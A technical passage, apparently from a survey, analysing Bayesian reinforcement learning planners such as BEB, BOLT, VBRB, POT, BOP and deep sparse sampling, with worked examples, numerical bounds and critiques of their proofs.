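The mistake comes from planning the last step as if there were something left to learn. If $\eta$ equals the number of steps left, it falls to 1 at the second step. BOLT's estimate after a failure is then 0.5, so it plays safe and earns the full 1.108. Araya-López and colleagues suggest a changing $\eta$ as future work, particularly for finite horizons. The same adjustment does not fix BEB with $\beta=2H^2$, because its estimate after a failure is still $1/3+2/4=0.83$.

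The gap widens as the horizon grows. Suppose the agent faces this choice forever with $\gamma=0.95$, and $p$ is actually 0.5, so each risky try loses 0.05 on average. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, Araya-López and colleagues use a planning horizon of about 150, which gives $\eta=150$ for BOLT and $\beta=45{,}000$ for BEB. If successes and failures come equally often, BOLT's estimate of $p$ after $n$ tries is $(n/2+150)/(n+150)$, which falls below 0.55 after 1,350 tries. BEB's estimate is $0.5+45{,}000/(1+n)$, which takes about 900,000 tries to fall below 0.55. At this discount factor, a reward 150 steps away counts for less than a two-thousandth of its value, so a Bayes-optimal agent would never experiment for that long.

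### How large the bounds are

The table gives the theorems' values for a problem the size of the Chain (five states, two actions), with $\gamma=0.95$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=150$. The bounds in the last row leave out constants and logarithms.

| Quantity | BOLT | BEB, discounted version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter that ensures optimism | $\eta=150$ | $\beta=45{,}000$ |
| Tries of the losing gamble described above | 1,350 | 900,000 |
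| Observations before a pair is known | $1.8\times10^8$ | $7.2\times10^8$ |
| Bound on the number of bad steps | $9\times10^{11}$ | $2\times10^{16}$ |

An agent that takes a million steps per second would need ten days to take as many suboptimal steps as BOLT's bound allows, and about 640 years to take as many as BEB's allows.

Most of the difference between the two bounds comes from the proof for BEB. The thresholds for a known pair are of the same order, $H^2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$. But the discounted proof for BEB allows a reward of up to $2\beta=4H^2$ at each unknown pair, so it weights $W$ by $4H^2/(1-\gamma)$. BOLT leaves the rewards unchanged, so its weight is only $1/(1-\gamma)$. Applying Kolter and Ng's cap of $H$ to the bonus would reduce the $H^4$ in BEB's bound to $H^3$, which is about $10^{14}$ here.

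The discounted proofs also seem to undercount bad steps. They divide the number of possible visits to unknown pairs by $\Pr(W)$, which treats each bad step as a separate chance of such a visit. But $W$ covers a window of $H$ steps, and the windows of neighbouring steps overlap. For example, an agent walking down a 150-step corridor to an unfamiliar door can act badly at every step and make only one visit to an unknown pair. Kolter and Ng include a factor of $H$ for this reason, as does the general theorem of Strehl and colleagues. Including it here raises the bounds to about $1.4\times10^{14}$ for BOLT and $3\times10^{18}$ for BEB.

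A second gap arises because the proofs for BOLT and discounted BEB do not freeze counts. Araya-López and colleagues present it as an advantage that their proofs do not require the agent to stop learning. In the original proof, however, freezing keeps the counts the same while the agent visits only known pairs. The agent therefore keeps following the same plan, and a plan that is likely to reach an unknown pair in the model is equally likely to reach one in reality. Without freezing, the agent replans after every step and may abandon a plan before reaching the unknown pair. The proofs for BOLT and discounted BEB do not rule out that this happens repeatedly. Freezing the counts of known pairs would close this gap.

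Even without these corrections, BOLT's bound is far from the best available. Ma and Lee's 2025 bound, for a planner measured against the true-model optimum, is about $8\times10^8$ for the same problem, a thousand times smaller.

### VBRB: a bonus from the posterior variance

BEB's bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried a pair. This is appropriate for a flat Dirichlet prior, but it ignores everything else that a prior can express. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compute the bonus from the spread of the posterior instead:

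$$\hat R(s,a)=\beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a)+\beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_P(s'|s,a)}.$$

Here $\sigma_R(s,a)$ is the posterior standard deviation of the pair's mean reward, and $\sigma^2_P(s'|s,a)$ is the posterior variance of the probability of moving to $s'$. If the rewards are known, the first term is zero. The variances measure the agent's uncertainty about the model, not the randomness of the environment, so they tend to shrink with experience even if outcomes stay random.

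The difference matters when observing one state-action pair gives information about others. Sorg and colleagues use a version of the computer game Hunt the Wumpus, in which an agent explores a cave with hidden pits and a monster. A breeze in one square means there is a pit next to it, so a single observation changes the posterior for several squares the agent has never entered. A count-based bonus would not change for any of those squares.

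The variance can also rise after a surprising observation. Suppose the risky action in the two-step example has prior counts (1, 99). One success nearly doubles the posterior variance of $p$, from 0.000098 to 0.00019, and so increases VBRB's bonus, while BEB's bonus shrinks from $\beta/101$ to $\beta/102$.

VBRB's theorem rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a random variable lies $k$ or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $1/k^2$. The posterior mean of each transition probability is its value in the average model, so the inequality limits how far the true model is likely to be from the average one. Applying it to every next state and adding up the failure probabilities shows that, with probability above $1-\rho$, every transition probability of a pair is within

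$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma_P^2(s'|s,a)}$$

of its posterior mean. An error of this size in each of $S$ probabilities, multiplied by the largest possible discounted future value $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, limits the error in the value of the action. For known rewards, Sorg and colleagues therefore set $\beta_P=\gamma S/((1-\gamma)\sqrt\rho)$. With this bonus, the planner's value is at least the true-model optimum at every planning step with probability at least $1-2S^2A^2\rho$.

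The version of VBRB in the theorem replans only when a pair becomes known, which happens at most $SA$ times. A pair is known after $C(s,a)$ observations, enough to bring its bonus below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/4$ with high probability. The theorem then states that, with probability at least $1-4\delta$, the agent is within $4\varepsilon$ of the optimum of the true MDP on all but

$$O\left(\frac{\sum_{s,a}C(s,a)}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac1\delta\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

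steps. The proof assumes that trying one pair never increases the number of observations that another needs.

Some later papers describe this theorem as a near Bayes-optimality result, while Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, put VBRB with the PAC-MDP algorithms. It is not a PAC-BAMDP theorem, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the true MDP, a benchmark that Sorg and colleagues contrast with Kolter and Ng's Bayesian one. But it also assumes that the true MDP is drawn from the agent's prior, while PAC-MDP requires a guarantee for every fixed MDP. VBRB therefore has the same kind of guarantee as BOSS, a PAC-MDP bound averaged over the prior, and the same weakness in environments that are very unlikely under the prior.

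The bonus in the theorem is very large. In the two-step example, with $\delta=0.1$ and two steps in place of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, it is 117 per step for the risky action, which makes that action appear to be worth 235 in total. Chebyshev's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior, so it needs a wide margin to be safe. To reach a failure probability of one in a thousand, for example, it has to allow 32 standard deviations, where 3.3 would do for a normal distribution. The bound suffers accordingly. For a flat Dirichlet prior and known rewards, $C(s,a)$ is of order $S^4A^2/(\delta\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6)$, and the number of bad steps is of order

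$$\frac{S^5A^3}{\delta\,\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^8}.$$

For the problem in the table and $\delta=0.1$, this is about $6\times10^{21}$. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, while the bounds for BEB and BOLT grow only with its logarithm. The definition of PAC-MDP allows either rate of growth.

For the flat Dirichlet prior, the square root of the summed variances is at most $1/\sqrt{n_{s,a}+1}$, so VBRB behaves much like MBIE-EB, the non-Bayesian planner with a $1/\sqrt n$ bonus. Sorg and colleagues say they have in effect rederived MBIE-EB by Bayesian methods. Their theorem is more useful when the prior is informative. If the agent knows that the environment is deterministic but not which state each action leads to, trying a state-action pair once reveals where it leads, so $C(s,a)$ is at most 1. The bound for the problem in the table then falls from $6\times10^{21}$ to about 400,000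 steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither BEB nor BOLT has a theorem for such a prior.

### POT: imagining only likely transitions

BOLT allows the same number of imagined transitions to every next state, even those the agent has good reason to think nearly impossible. With $H=150$, it plans as if a transition it has never seen in a thousand tries might soon happen 150 times in a row. Kawaguchi and Araya-López compare this with our beliefs about nuclear accidents. We may come to believe that accidents are more likely than we now think, but it would be impractical to plan for someday believing that they happen daily.

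Their planner, POT, therefore varies the number of imagined transitions with the current estimate:

$$\theta(s,a,s')=\beta\left(\mu+\sigma+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\beta}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the probability of moving to $s'$. (The paper describes $\sigma$ as a variance, but the proof uses it as a standard deviation.) Whenever $\theta$ exceeds $H$, POT uses $H$ instead. Otherwise POT works like BOLT, with $\theta$ in place of $\eta$.

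A small $\beta$ has the intended effect in the two-step example. With $\beta=1$, POT starts with 1.50 imagined successes and takes the risk. After a failure, it uses only 1.28, estimates the success probability at 0.532 and takes the safe action, so it earns the Bayes-optimal 1.108. BOLT with a constant $\eta$ of 1.50 would estimate 0.555 after the failure and take the risk again.

POT's theorem has a different benchmark from BOLT's, because POT can use fewer imagined transitions than the longest run of observations that a Bayes-optimal agent considers. Kawaguchi and Araya-López define this benchmark, "probably upper bounded" (PUB) Bayesian planning, to leave out implausible learning. For each transition, it sets a limit $z$ on plausible occurrences within the horizon, and further occurrences in the plan leave the counts unchanged. In the paper's example, a transition whose probability is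 at most 0.01 should occur fewer than three times, so the planner considers at most two updates for it.

The limit $z$ comes from two inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper limit of $\mu+\lambda\sigma$ on the true probability, and Hoeffding's inequality then limits how often an event with that probability occurs in $H$ steps. If $\beta=H\lambda$ with $\lambda\ge1$, then $\theta$ is at least $z$ with probability at least $(1-1/\lambda^2)^2$. The induction that proved BOLT optimistic then shows that POT is optimistic relative to PUB planning. Its theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, POT is within $\varepsilon$ of the PUB-optimal value on all but

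$$O\left(\frac{SA\,\theta^2}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2SA}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. (The paper prints the inequality between the two values the wrong way round.) Since $\theta$ is at most $H$, this bound is never larger than BOLT's.

The smaller bound is for PUB optimality, which Kawaguchi and Araya-López call a weaker concept than Bayes-optimality. They leave the exact relationship between the two to future work. No inequality between the two values is obvious, because ignoring additional successes makes an action look worse than it would to a Bayes-optimal agent, while ignoring additional failures makes it look better. In the extreme case where $z$ is zero for every transition, PUB planning is planning with the average model, and EXPLOIT is PUB-optimal.

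The theorem also requires a large $\beta$, which removes most of the difference between POT and BOLT. The condition is $\lambda^2\ge4SAc/\delta$, where $c$ is the number of times the agent recomputes its values. The formula for $\theta$ never gives less than $\sqrt{\beta/2}=\sqrt{H\lambda/2}$, so once $\lambda$ reaches $2H$, every $\theta$ is at the cap and POT is identical to BOLT with $\eta=H$. For five states, two actions, $\delta=0.1$ and $H=150$, this happens when $c$ reaches 225, which takes 225 steps if the agent replans at every step. Kawaguchi and Araya-López cite the limit $c\le SA$ from Sorg and colleagues, but that limit assumes that the agent replans only when a state-action pair becomes known. Even with $c=10$, POT differs from BOLT only for next states whose $\mu+\sigma$ is below about 0.0085.

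When its parameters are large enough for its theorem to apply, POT is usually the same as BOLT and has BOLT's guarantee against the full Bayes-optimal value, but it has no guarantee with the small parameters that make it adaptive. In the Chain experiments, Kawaguchi and Araya-López got the best results with $\beta=3.2$, far below what the theorem requires.

### Later planners with regret bounds

More recent planners also build optimism into a single calculation, but their theorems bound regret rather than the number of bad steps. Bayes-UCBVI, introduced in *From Dirichlet to Rubin* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022), extends a bandit method to tasks that restart in episodes. Instead of adding a bonus, it values each action at a high quantile of the posterior distribution of its value, a level that the true value probably does not exceed.

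In the two-step example, the 75 percent quantile of $p$ is 0.75 at the start and 0.5 after one failure, so an agent that uses this quantile explores and then stops at the right time. An agent that uses the 90 percent quantile, which is 0.68 after one failure, would take the risk again. A quantile therefore needs tuning, as a bonus does, but it can never exceed the largest possible value, and it accounts for the whole shape of the posterior.

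Tiapkin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, ignoring logarithms, over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, for problems in which the transition probabilities may differ at each step of the episode. This is the best possible rate for such problems, and posterior sampling also achieves it.

K-learning, from *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), computes an optimistic score, the K-value, for each action and then chooses actions at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the score. Ignoring logarithms, its Bayesian regret over $T$ real steps is at most of order $L\sqrt{SAT}$, where $L$ is the horizon. This matched the best bound for posterior sampling at the time and is within a factor of $\sqrt L$ of the lower limit for any algorithm, which is a factor of ten for a horizon of 100 steps.

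## What does a search over future beliefs lose when it is cut back?

BEB, BOLT, VBRB and POT hold the posterior fixed while they plan and use optimism to compensate. A forward search updates the posterior inside the plan, as the Bayes-optimal agent does, so it does not need this optimism. With unlimited computation, it finds the Bayes-optimal action. The tree of hyper-states grows too fast to search in full, so every practical version omits deep levels, some next states, some actions, or the freedom to change policy at every step.

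### Stopping at a fixed depth

Full forward search to depth $d$ omits only what lies below its last level. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the true value of a leaf is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a leaf value of zero is too low by at most that amount. Each backward step averages the errors of the next hyper-states and multiplies them by $\gamma$, and choosing the best action cannot enlarge the largest error. At the root, the error is therefore at most

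$$\frac{\gamma^d R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.95$, a search needs 59 levels to bring the error below 5 percent of the largest possible value. The Chain (five states, two actions) has ten branches per level under a flat prior, so a search that deep has $10^{59}$ leaves.

The same limit applies to the loss from acting on the search. With zero at the leaves, the search never overestimates. If $Q_d$ is its estimate, $\hat a$ the action it picks and $a^*$ the Bayes-optimal action, then

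$$Q^*(\hat a)\;\ge\;Q_d(\hat a)\;\ge\;Q_d(a^*)\;\ge\;Q^*(a^*)-\frac{\gamma^dR_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The losses do not accumulate when the agent replans. After each move, the best new $d$-step plan is worth at least as much as the remaining $d-1$ steps of the old one, so the agent's total return is at least the value its first search computed. A deep enough search therefore stays within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimal at every step and satisfies the PAC-BAMDP definition with no bad steps, but it can require a lot of computation.

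Planners whose errors can be positive or negative lack this protection. *Optimistic Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (Busoniu and Munos, 2012) uses the general rule that a loss of $\varepsilon$ on each decision can add up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over a run, or $20\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.95$.

In the two-step example, a one-step search plays safe and a two-step search explores. Other experiments need a deeper search. Suppose the 100-step version has a third action that earns nothing but reveals whether $p$ is above 0.55. An agent that knows the answer earns 0.651 per step on average, so testing first earns an expected $0.651(n-1)$ over $n$ steps, compared with $0.55n$ for playing safe. Testing is better only when $n$ is at least 7, so a six-level search rejects it at every step, however many branches it examines.

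Better leaf values shorten the search. Dimitrakakis (2009), in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, points out that beliefs change more slowly as data accumulate, so the average model at a leaf stays roughly right for some time after the search stops. If the count is $k$ at the leaf and $n$ later on, a mean probability can have moved by at most $(n-k)/n$. Dimitrakakis therefore replaces the truncation error for rewards up to 1 with

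$$\sum_{n=k}^{\infty}\gamma^n\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

For $\gamma=0.95$ and $k=10$ this is 6.2, compared with 12.0 for zero leaves, where the largest value is 20. The sum assumes that every step adds an observation of the same action, and it ignores errors that carry over from one state to the next. It suits a slot machine better than the Chain, where ten steps may be spread over ten state-action pairs. The lemma behind the sum also uses too small a bound, $1/(2(n+1))$, on how much one observation can change the mean. With counts (1, 2), a success moves the mean from 1/3 to 1/2, a change of 1/6, but the bound is 1/8. Doubling the bound corrects this, and the sum above already uses the doubled value.

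### Following only some of the next states

Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed sparse sampling in 1999 for ordinary MDPs with very many states. At each node the planner draws $C$ next states for each action, repeats this for each drawn state down to depth $d$, and then applies the Bellman equation to the sampled tree. In a BAMDP, it draws the next states from the posterior means and updates the counts along each branch. Asmuth and Littman give the tree's size as $(AC)^d$, which does not depend on the number of states. They therefore consider sparse sampling a natural choice for a BAMDP, which has infinitely many hyper-states.

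| Tree for five states and two actions | Branches per level | Leaves at depth 10 | Leaves at depth 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full forward search | 10 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{59}$ |
| Sparse sampling, $C=3$ | 6 | $6\times10^7$ | $8\times10^{45}$ |

With large enough $C$ and $d$, the planner's value estimate is accurate with high probability, but the two-step example shows how large $C$ may have to be. Suppose the planner computes immediate rewards exactly and samples only the next states. If a fraction $f$ of the $C$ draws are "paid", it values the risky action at $1.05+0.117f$, so it explores when $f$ is above 3/7. The probability of this is one half with $C=3$ and 93 percent with $C=100$. If the planner also estimates the immediate reward from its draws, it needs about 10,000 draws to reach 93 percent. A sparse tree with $C=3$ saves a factor of 165 at depth 10, but in a close decision like this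 one it chooses correctly only half the time.

Grill, Valko and Munos (2026), in *Blazing the trails before beating the path*, first presented in 2016, put the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ at about $(1/\varepsilon)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. This grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ because the number of samples is $C$ raised to the power of the depth, where $C$ grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ and the depth grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They cite a polynomial bound for uniform sampling when each action has at most $N$ possible next states, with exponent $2+\log(NA)/\log(1/\gamma)$. For the Chain at $\gamma=0.95$ that exponent is 47, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about $10^{14}$.

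Bayesian sparse sampling, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2005, concentrates its samples on promising actions. As Asmuth and Littman describe it, the planner simulates trajectories from the current hyper-state to a fixed depth. At each node it draws one model from the posterior, solves it and follows the action that is best in that model. It then computes values from the leaves upwards, as in sparse sampling. In the two-step example, the simulations take the risky action 45 percent of the time at the start, 70 percent after a success and 20 percent after a failure, so the planner rarely simulates repeating a gamble that has just failed. Solving a model at every node takes a lot of computation, which limits the method, but unlike sparse sampling it can handle continuous actions.

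Asmuth and Littman state that the method reaches Bayes-optimal behaviour in the limit because it backs up values the way sparse sampling does. That holds only if the simulations eventually try every action that matters. Posterior sampling never proposes the test action above, so a tree grown by this rule never contains it. In that problem, more simulations bring the planner closer to the best plan that omits the test.

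Arumugam and Singh mention a related planner by Castro and Precup (2007), which also samples a sparse tree but finds the values by linear programming. This is possible because the optimal values are the smallest numbers for which each hyper-state's value is at least the value of taking any action there. The method approximates the value function to keep the program small, and it has no error bound.

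### Discarding actions with upper and lower bounds

A search can drop an action without any loss if the most the action could be worth is less than another action is certain to be worth. Dimitrakakis uses two bounds on the Bayes-optimal value that need no search over beliefs. With $M$ drawn from the posterior $\phi$ and $\bar\pi$ the best policy for the average model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\phi}\big[V_M^{\bar\pi}(s)\big]\;\le\;V^*(s,\phi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\phi}\big[V_M^*(s)\big].$$

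The lower bound is the value of following one fixed policy without learning, and the upper bound is the average value of acting optimally if the true model were known. In the two-step example, they are 1.10 and 1.3025. The planner estimates both by sampling models from the posterior. For the upper bound, it solves each sampled model and averages the optimal values.

For the first action, the bounds put the value of playing safe between 1.10 and 1.201 and the value of taking the risk between 1.05 and 1.151. The ranges overlap, so the planner can discard neither. Expanding the safe action gives its exact value, 1.10, which is still below the upper bound for the risky one. The planner therefore has to expand the risky action too, which gives 1.108, so pruning saves nothing when two actions are this close.

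Dimitrakakis first shows that sampling the leaf values in a fixed-depth search adds only a logarithmic factor to the computation. For the Chain with rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.95$ and a permitted loss of 1, the lemma requires 72 levels and about 330 samples per leaf.

The two branch-and-bound algorithms that follow choose where to deepen the tree. In the simpler one, each round adds a sample to the upper bound of every leaf and expands the leaf with the highest average. A first action that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ then attracts expansions down to at least depth

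$$k_0=\log_\gamma\big(\Delta(1-\gamma)\big),$$

because above that depth even a correct upper bound cannot rule it out. For $\Delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.95$ that is 59 levels, the same number as before. Past $k_0$, the bound on the probability of continuing to depth $k$ is of order $\exp(-2(k-k_0)\Delta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$. It falls so slowly that it reaches 1 percent only after about 980 levels.

The improved algorithm also reuses the samples taken at inner nodes on the way down. It averages only those from the deeper half of the path, since upper bounds from near the root are too loose. Its bound falls with the square of $k-k_0$ and no longer depends on $\Delta$, and for the same numbers it is negligible by about level 118. These figures are for the worst case, in which only one path through a branch has positive probability. Both lemmas limit only the depth of the search, so the number of nodes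 can still grow exponentially in $k_0$. Dimitrakakis left experiments and the number of bad steps in the real environment to later work.

### Bayesian optimistic planning

*Optimistic Planning for Belief-Augmented Markov Decision Processes* (Fonteneau, Busoniu and Munos, 2013) uses the same idea in a planner with a fixed budget and proves a theorem about the quality of a single decision. The planner, Bayesian optimistic planning (BOP), applies an existing planner for known MDPs to the BAMDP. Their French paper, *Planification Optimiste dans les Processus Décisionnels de Markov avec Croyance*, gives the details of the algorithm.

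BOP assumes a flat Dirichlet prior and rewards between 0 and 1. It may expand $n$ nodes before each real action, and each expansion adds a child for every action and every next state. Each action has an upper bound, computed with $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the leaves, and a lower bound, computed with zero. An expansion then takes three steps:

1. Starting from the root, follow the action with the highest upper bound at each node, and keep all of its possible next states. The result is a subtree that represents the most promising policy.
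2. Among the leaves $x$ of this subtree, choose the one with the largest $P(x)\,\gamma^{d(x)}$, where $P(x)$ is the probability of reaching $x$ and $d(x)$ is its depth.
3. Expand that leaf and update the bounds above it.

After $n$ expansions the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

The rule in step 2 finds the leaf that could lower the root's upper bound the most. A leaf at depth $d$ adds $P(x)\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$ to that bound for rewards not yet seen. If the next rewards are zero, this term shrinks to $P(x)\gamma^{d+1}/(1-\gamma)$, a decrease of $P(x)\gamma^d$.

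The table shows BOP applied to the version of the example in which the agent chooses forever, with $\gamma=0.9$. Each row gives the bounds after that row's expansion.

| Node expanded | Upper bound, safe | Upper bound, risky | Lower bound, safe | Lower bound, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.550 | 9.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| After safe | 9.145 | 9.500 | 1.045 | 0.500 |
| After risky, paid | 9.145 | 9.350 | 1.045 | 0.800 |
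| After risky, unpaid | 9.145 | 9.148 | 1.045 | 1.048 |

BOP chooses the safe action with a budget of three and the risky action, which is Bayes-optimal, with a budget of four. The upper bounds are still far above the true value of about 6, so BOP can choose correctly long before its bounds can prove that the choice is optimal.

The theorem concerns simple regret, the loss from taking the chosen action once and acting Bayes-optimally afterwards. For every hyper-state there is a number $\kappa$ between 0 and $\log(SA)/\log(1/\gamma)$ such that the simple regret after $n$ expansions is

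$$\tilde O\big(n^{-1/\kappa}\big)\quad\text{if }\kappa>0,\qquad O\big(e^{-(n/a)^{1/b}}\big)\quad\text{if }\kappa=0,$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$. Either way the regret goes to zero as $n$ grows, so BOP converges to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

According to the theorem, BOP's regret falls exponentially with the planning budget only when $\kappa=0$, although the survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues reports an exponential rate without that condition. Otherwise the rate is polynomial and can be very slow. For the Chain at $\gamma=0.95$, $\kappa$ can be as large as 45, and halving the regret then takes about $3\times10^{13}$ times the budget.

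The exponent $\kappa$ comes from Busoniu and Munos, who proved the theorem for known MDPs. It measures how fast the number of important nodes, about $\varepsilon^{-\kappa}$, grows as the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A node is important if it belongs to a nearly optimal policy and contributes enough to that policy's value. If all rewards and all probabilities are equal, every node is important, $\kappa$ takes its largest value, and BOP does no better than expanding the tree level by level. If transitions are deterministic and only one policy earns any reward, $\kappa$ is zero.

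That easy case cannot arise under the flat Dirichlet prior that BOP assumes, provided that there are at least two states and the prior allows every next state. Under this prior, any particular sequence of $d$ next states has a probability of at least $S^{-d}$, up to a factor that is polynomial in $d$. All $S^d$ nodes at depth $d$ of the best policy are therefore important as long as $(\gamma/S)^d$ is above $\varepsilon$, up to similar factors. Their number grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, which gives

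$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{\log S}{\log(S/\gamma)}.$$

For the Chain this is 0.97, so the theorem's rate is never much better than $1/n$.

Busoniu and Munos also show that no planner can beat the worst-case rate on every known MDP. Their hard example puts the rewards just below the deepest level the planner can expand. A BAMDP with few physical states may never be that hard, because the same few rewards recur at every level. Fonteneau and colleagues conjecture that $\kappa$ approaches the exponent of the true MDP as the posterior concentrates.

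They tried BOP on the Chain with budgets of 50 to 500 expansions. As the budget grew, the total reward over 1,000 steps rose steadily from 256 to 309, while the best policy for the true model earns 368. These rewards are on a tenth of the scale that Poupart and colleagues use. A run took about five minutes at the smallest budget and ten hours, or 36 seconds per step, at the largest. Expanding the Chain's tree evenly takes 111 expansions to reach depth three and 1,111 to reach depth four, so even 500 expansions guarantee only three levels. At $\gamma=0.95$, that leaves a possible loss of 17 out of 20, so the guarantee explains little of the measured scores.

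### Searching over policies instead of actions

All of these trees branch at every step. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2020) presents deep sparse sampling (DSS), which branches only once every $K$ steps. At each branching node, the planner draws $N$ models from the posterior and solves them to get $N$ candidate policies. It simulates each policy $J$ times for $K$ steps, updating the posterior after every simulated step. It branches again at the end of each simulation until it has looked $T$ steps ahead, and gives the leaves a value of zero. The agent then follows the policy with the highest average return. In the experiments, it replanned after every real step.

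This takes on the order of $(NJ)^{T/K}$ simulations, whereas sparse sampling with $J$ draws per action would take $(AJ)^T$. For two actions, $N=J=4$, $K=10$ and $T=60$, that is about 17 million simulations compared with about $10^{54}$. The planner can therefore look much further ahead with the same number of simulations, and a tree 60 levels deep has little truncation error at $\gamma=0.95$.

DSS loses the ability to change policy within a block of $K$ steps. In the two-step example with $K=2$, its only candidates are to take the risk twice, worth 1.00, and to play safe twice, worth 1.10. It therefore cannot find the Bayes-optimal plan, which takes a second risk only if the first one succeeds. With $K=1$, DSS can find this plan if it estimates the policies' values accurately and its draws include both kinds of policy, which happens 87 percent of the time for $N=4$. For any $K$, DSS also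 never considers the test action, because its candidates are optimal policies of fully specified models.

Grover and colleagues compare DSS with the Bayes-optimal value. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V^{\text{DSS}}\;\ge\;V^*-2\varepsilon_0K\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma^K}-\frac{2(Kc+\gamma^K)}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(J/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

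The first loss comes from treating the posterior as fixed for $K$ steps, the second from considering only the policies of sampled models, and the third from sampling only finitely many models. The constants $\varepsilon_0$ and $c$ come from two assumptions about the posterior, both of which are problematic.

By the first assumption, treating the posterior as constant during the $h$-th block causes an error of at most $\varepsilon_0/h$, measured as the total difference between the two distributions. For an ordinary random outcome, the error typically falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt h$. After $n$ tries of the risky action, split evenly between its outcomes, one more observation changes the posterior by about $0.8/\sqrt n$. The proof still works with this rate, but the first loss becomes larger.

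The second assumption limits the product of the posterior densities of any two models to $c$ divided by the distance between them. A uniform prior over $p$ has $c=2$. After 100 tries split evenly between success and failure, the density has a higher peak and $c$ has risen to about 5.5, so the theorem becomes weaker as the agent learns. The proof needs only the average distance between two models drawn from the posterior. That average falls from 0.67 to 0.11 over the same 100 tries, so a theorem stated in terms of it would become stronger with data.

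The bound is also very loose. At $\gamma=0.95$ the largest possible value is 20, and the term with $\gamma^K$ alone exceeds 20 unless $K$ is at least 14. Reducing that term to 1 requires $K=72$, which multiplies $c$ by 2,880. With $J=4$ and $\delta=0.1$, reducing the last term to 1 requires 738 policies per node. In Grover and colleagues' experiments, two to eight policies worked best, with $K=5$ on the Chain for one version of the planner. The number of simulations $J$ appears only in a logarithm that weakens the bound as $J$ grows, so the theorem omits the error from judging a policy on a few runs.

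In every environment, the settings that worked best had only one or two blocks. With one block, as in the smaller grid and the maze, DSS draws a few policies, tries each a few times in simulation and keeps the best, so little of the search over future beliefs is left.

### When planning over beliefs is easy

The bounds so far depend on discounting or on the size of the tree. The search can also be limited by how long the agent still has something to learn. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon of a policy as the first step at which the agent is certain of the true model, whatever has happened on the way. The information horizon $I$ of the problem is the largest value over all policies. As in their analysis of exact value iteration, $\Theta$ is the list of candidate models, which must include the true one, $H$ is the horizon and $X$ is the set of hyper-states.

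The planner can solve every candidate model in advance and run the search over hyper-states only up to step $I$, which takes

$$O\Big(|\Theta||S||A|\big(|X|\,I+|S|(H-I)\big)\Big)$$

operations, compared with the earlier $|X||A||S||\Theta|H$. With a million hyper-states, $H=1{,}000$ and $I=10$, the cost falls by a factor of about 100.

The information horizon is a strict measure because it is defined by the worst policy. In the corridor with a prize at one end, an agent that walks straight to either end knows where the prize is after ten steps. An agent that paces in the middle never finds out, so the information horizon is infinite even though no good policy paces. The same happens in the two-step example, where playing safe yields no evidence. Random outcomes are also a problem, because if $p$ is either 0.4 or 0.8, no number of tries makes the agent completely certain. Arumugam and Singh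 suggest taking the worst case over a smaller class of policies. They also note that a designer will rarely know the information horizon, which their algorithms need as an input.

Their remedy for the second problem, and for the size of $X$, is to round beliefs. The planner chooses a finite set of beliefs, including certainty in each model, such that every possible belief is within $\delta$ of one of them, and it treats each belief as its nearest neighbour. The distance here is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Beliefs close to certainty become certain, which can make an infinite information horizon finite. The price is a loss at step $h$ of at most

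$$4\delta(H-h)(H-h+1)^2.$$

For ten steps and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, $\delta$ has to be 1/3,600. About 1,800 beliefs are then enough for two candidate models, but comparing volumes shows that five models need at least $2\times10^{12}$. The method therefore suits problems with few candidate models and a short horizon.

Rounding works because a policy's Bayesian value is an average over models, weighted by the belief, so any policy has nearly the same value under two close beliefs. Lee, Choudhury and colleagues (2018) had already used this kind of smoothness for problems with continuous states and actions. Their algorithm covers the space of states, beliefs and actions with a finite set of samples. It has a PAC guarantee if the value function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its value changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Lipschitz continuity over beliefs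 follows from the averaging, but over physical states and actions it is an extra assumption, which fails when, for example, a door is either open or locked.

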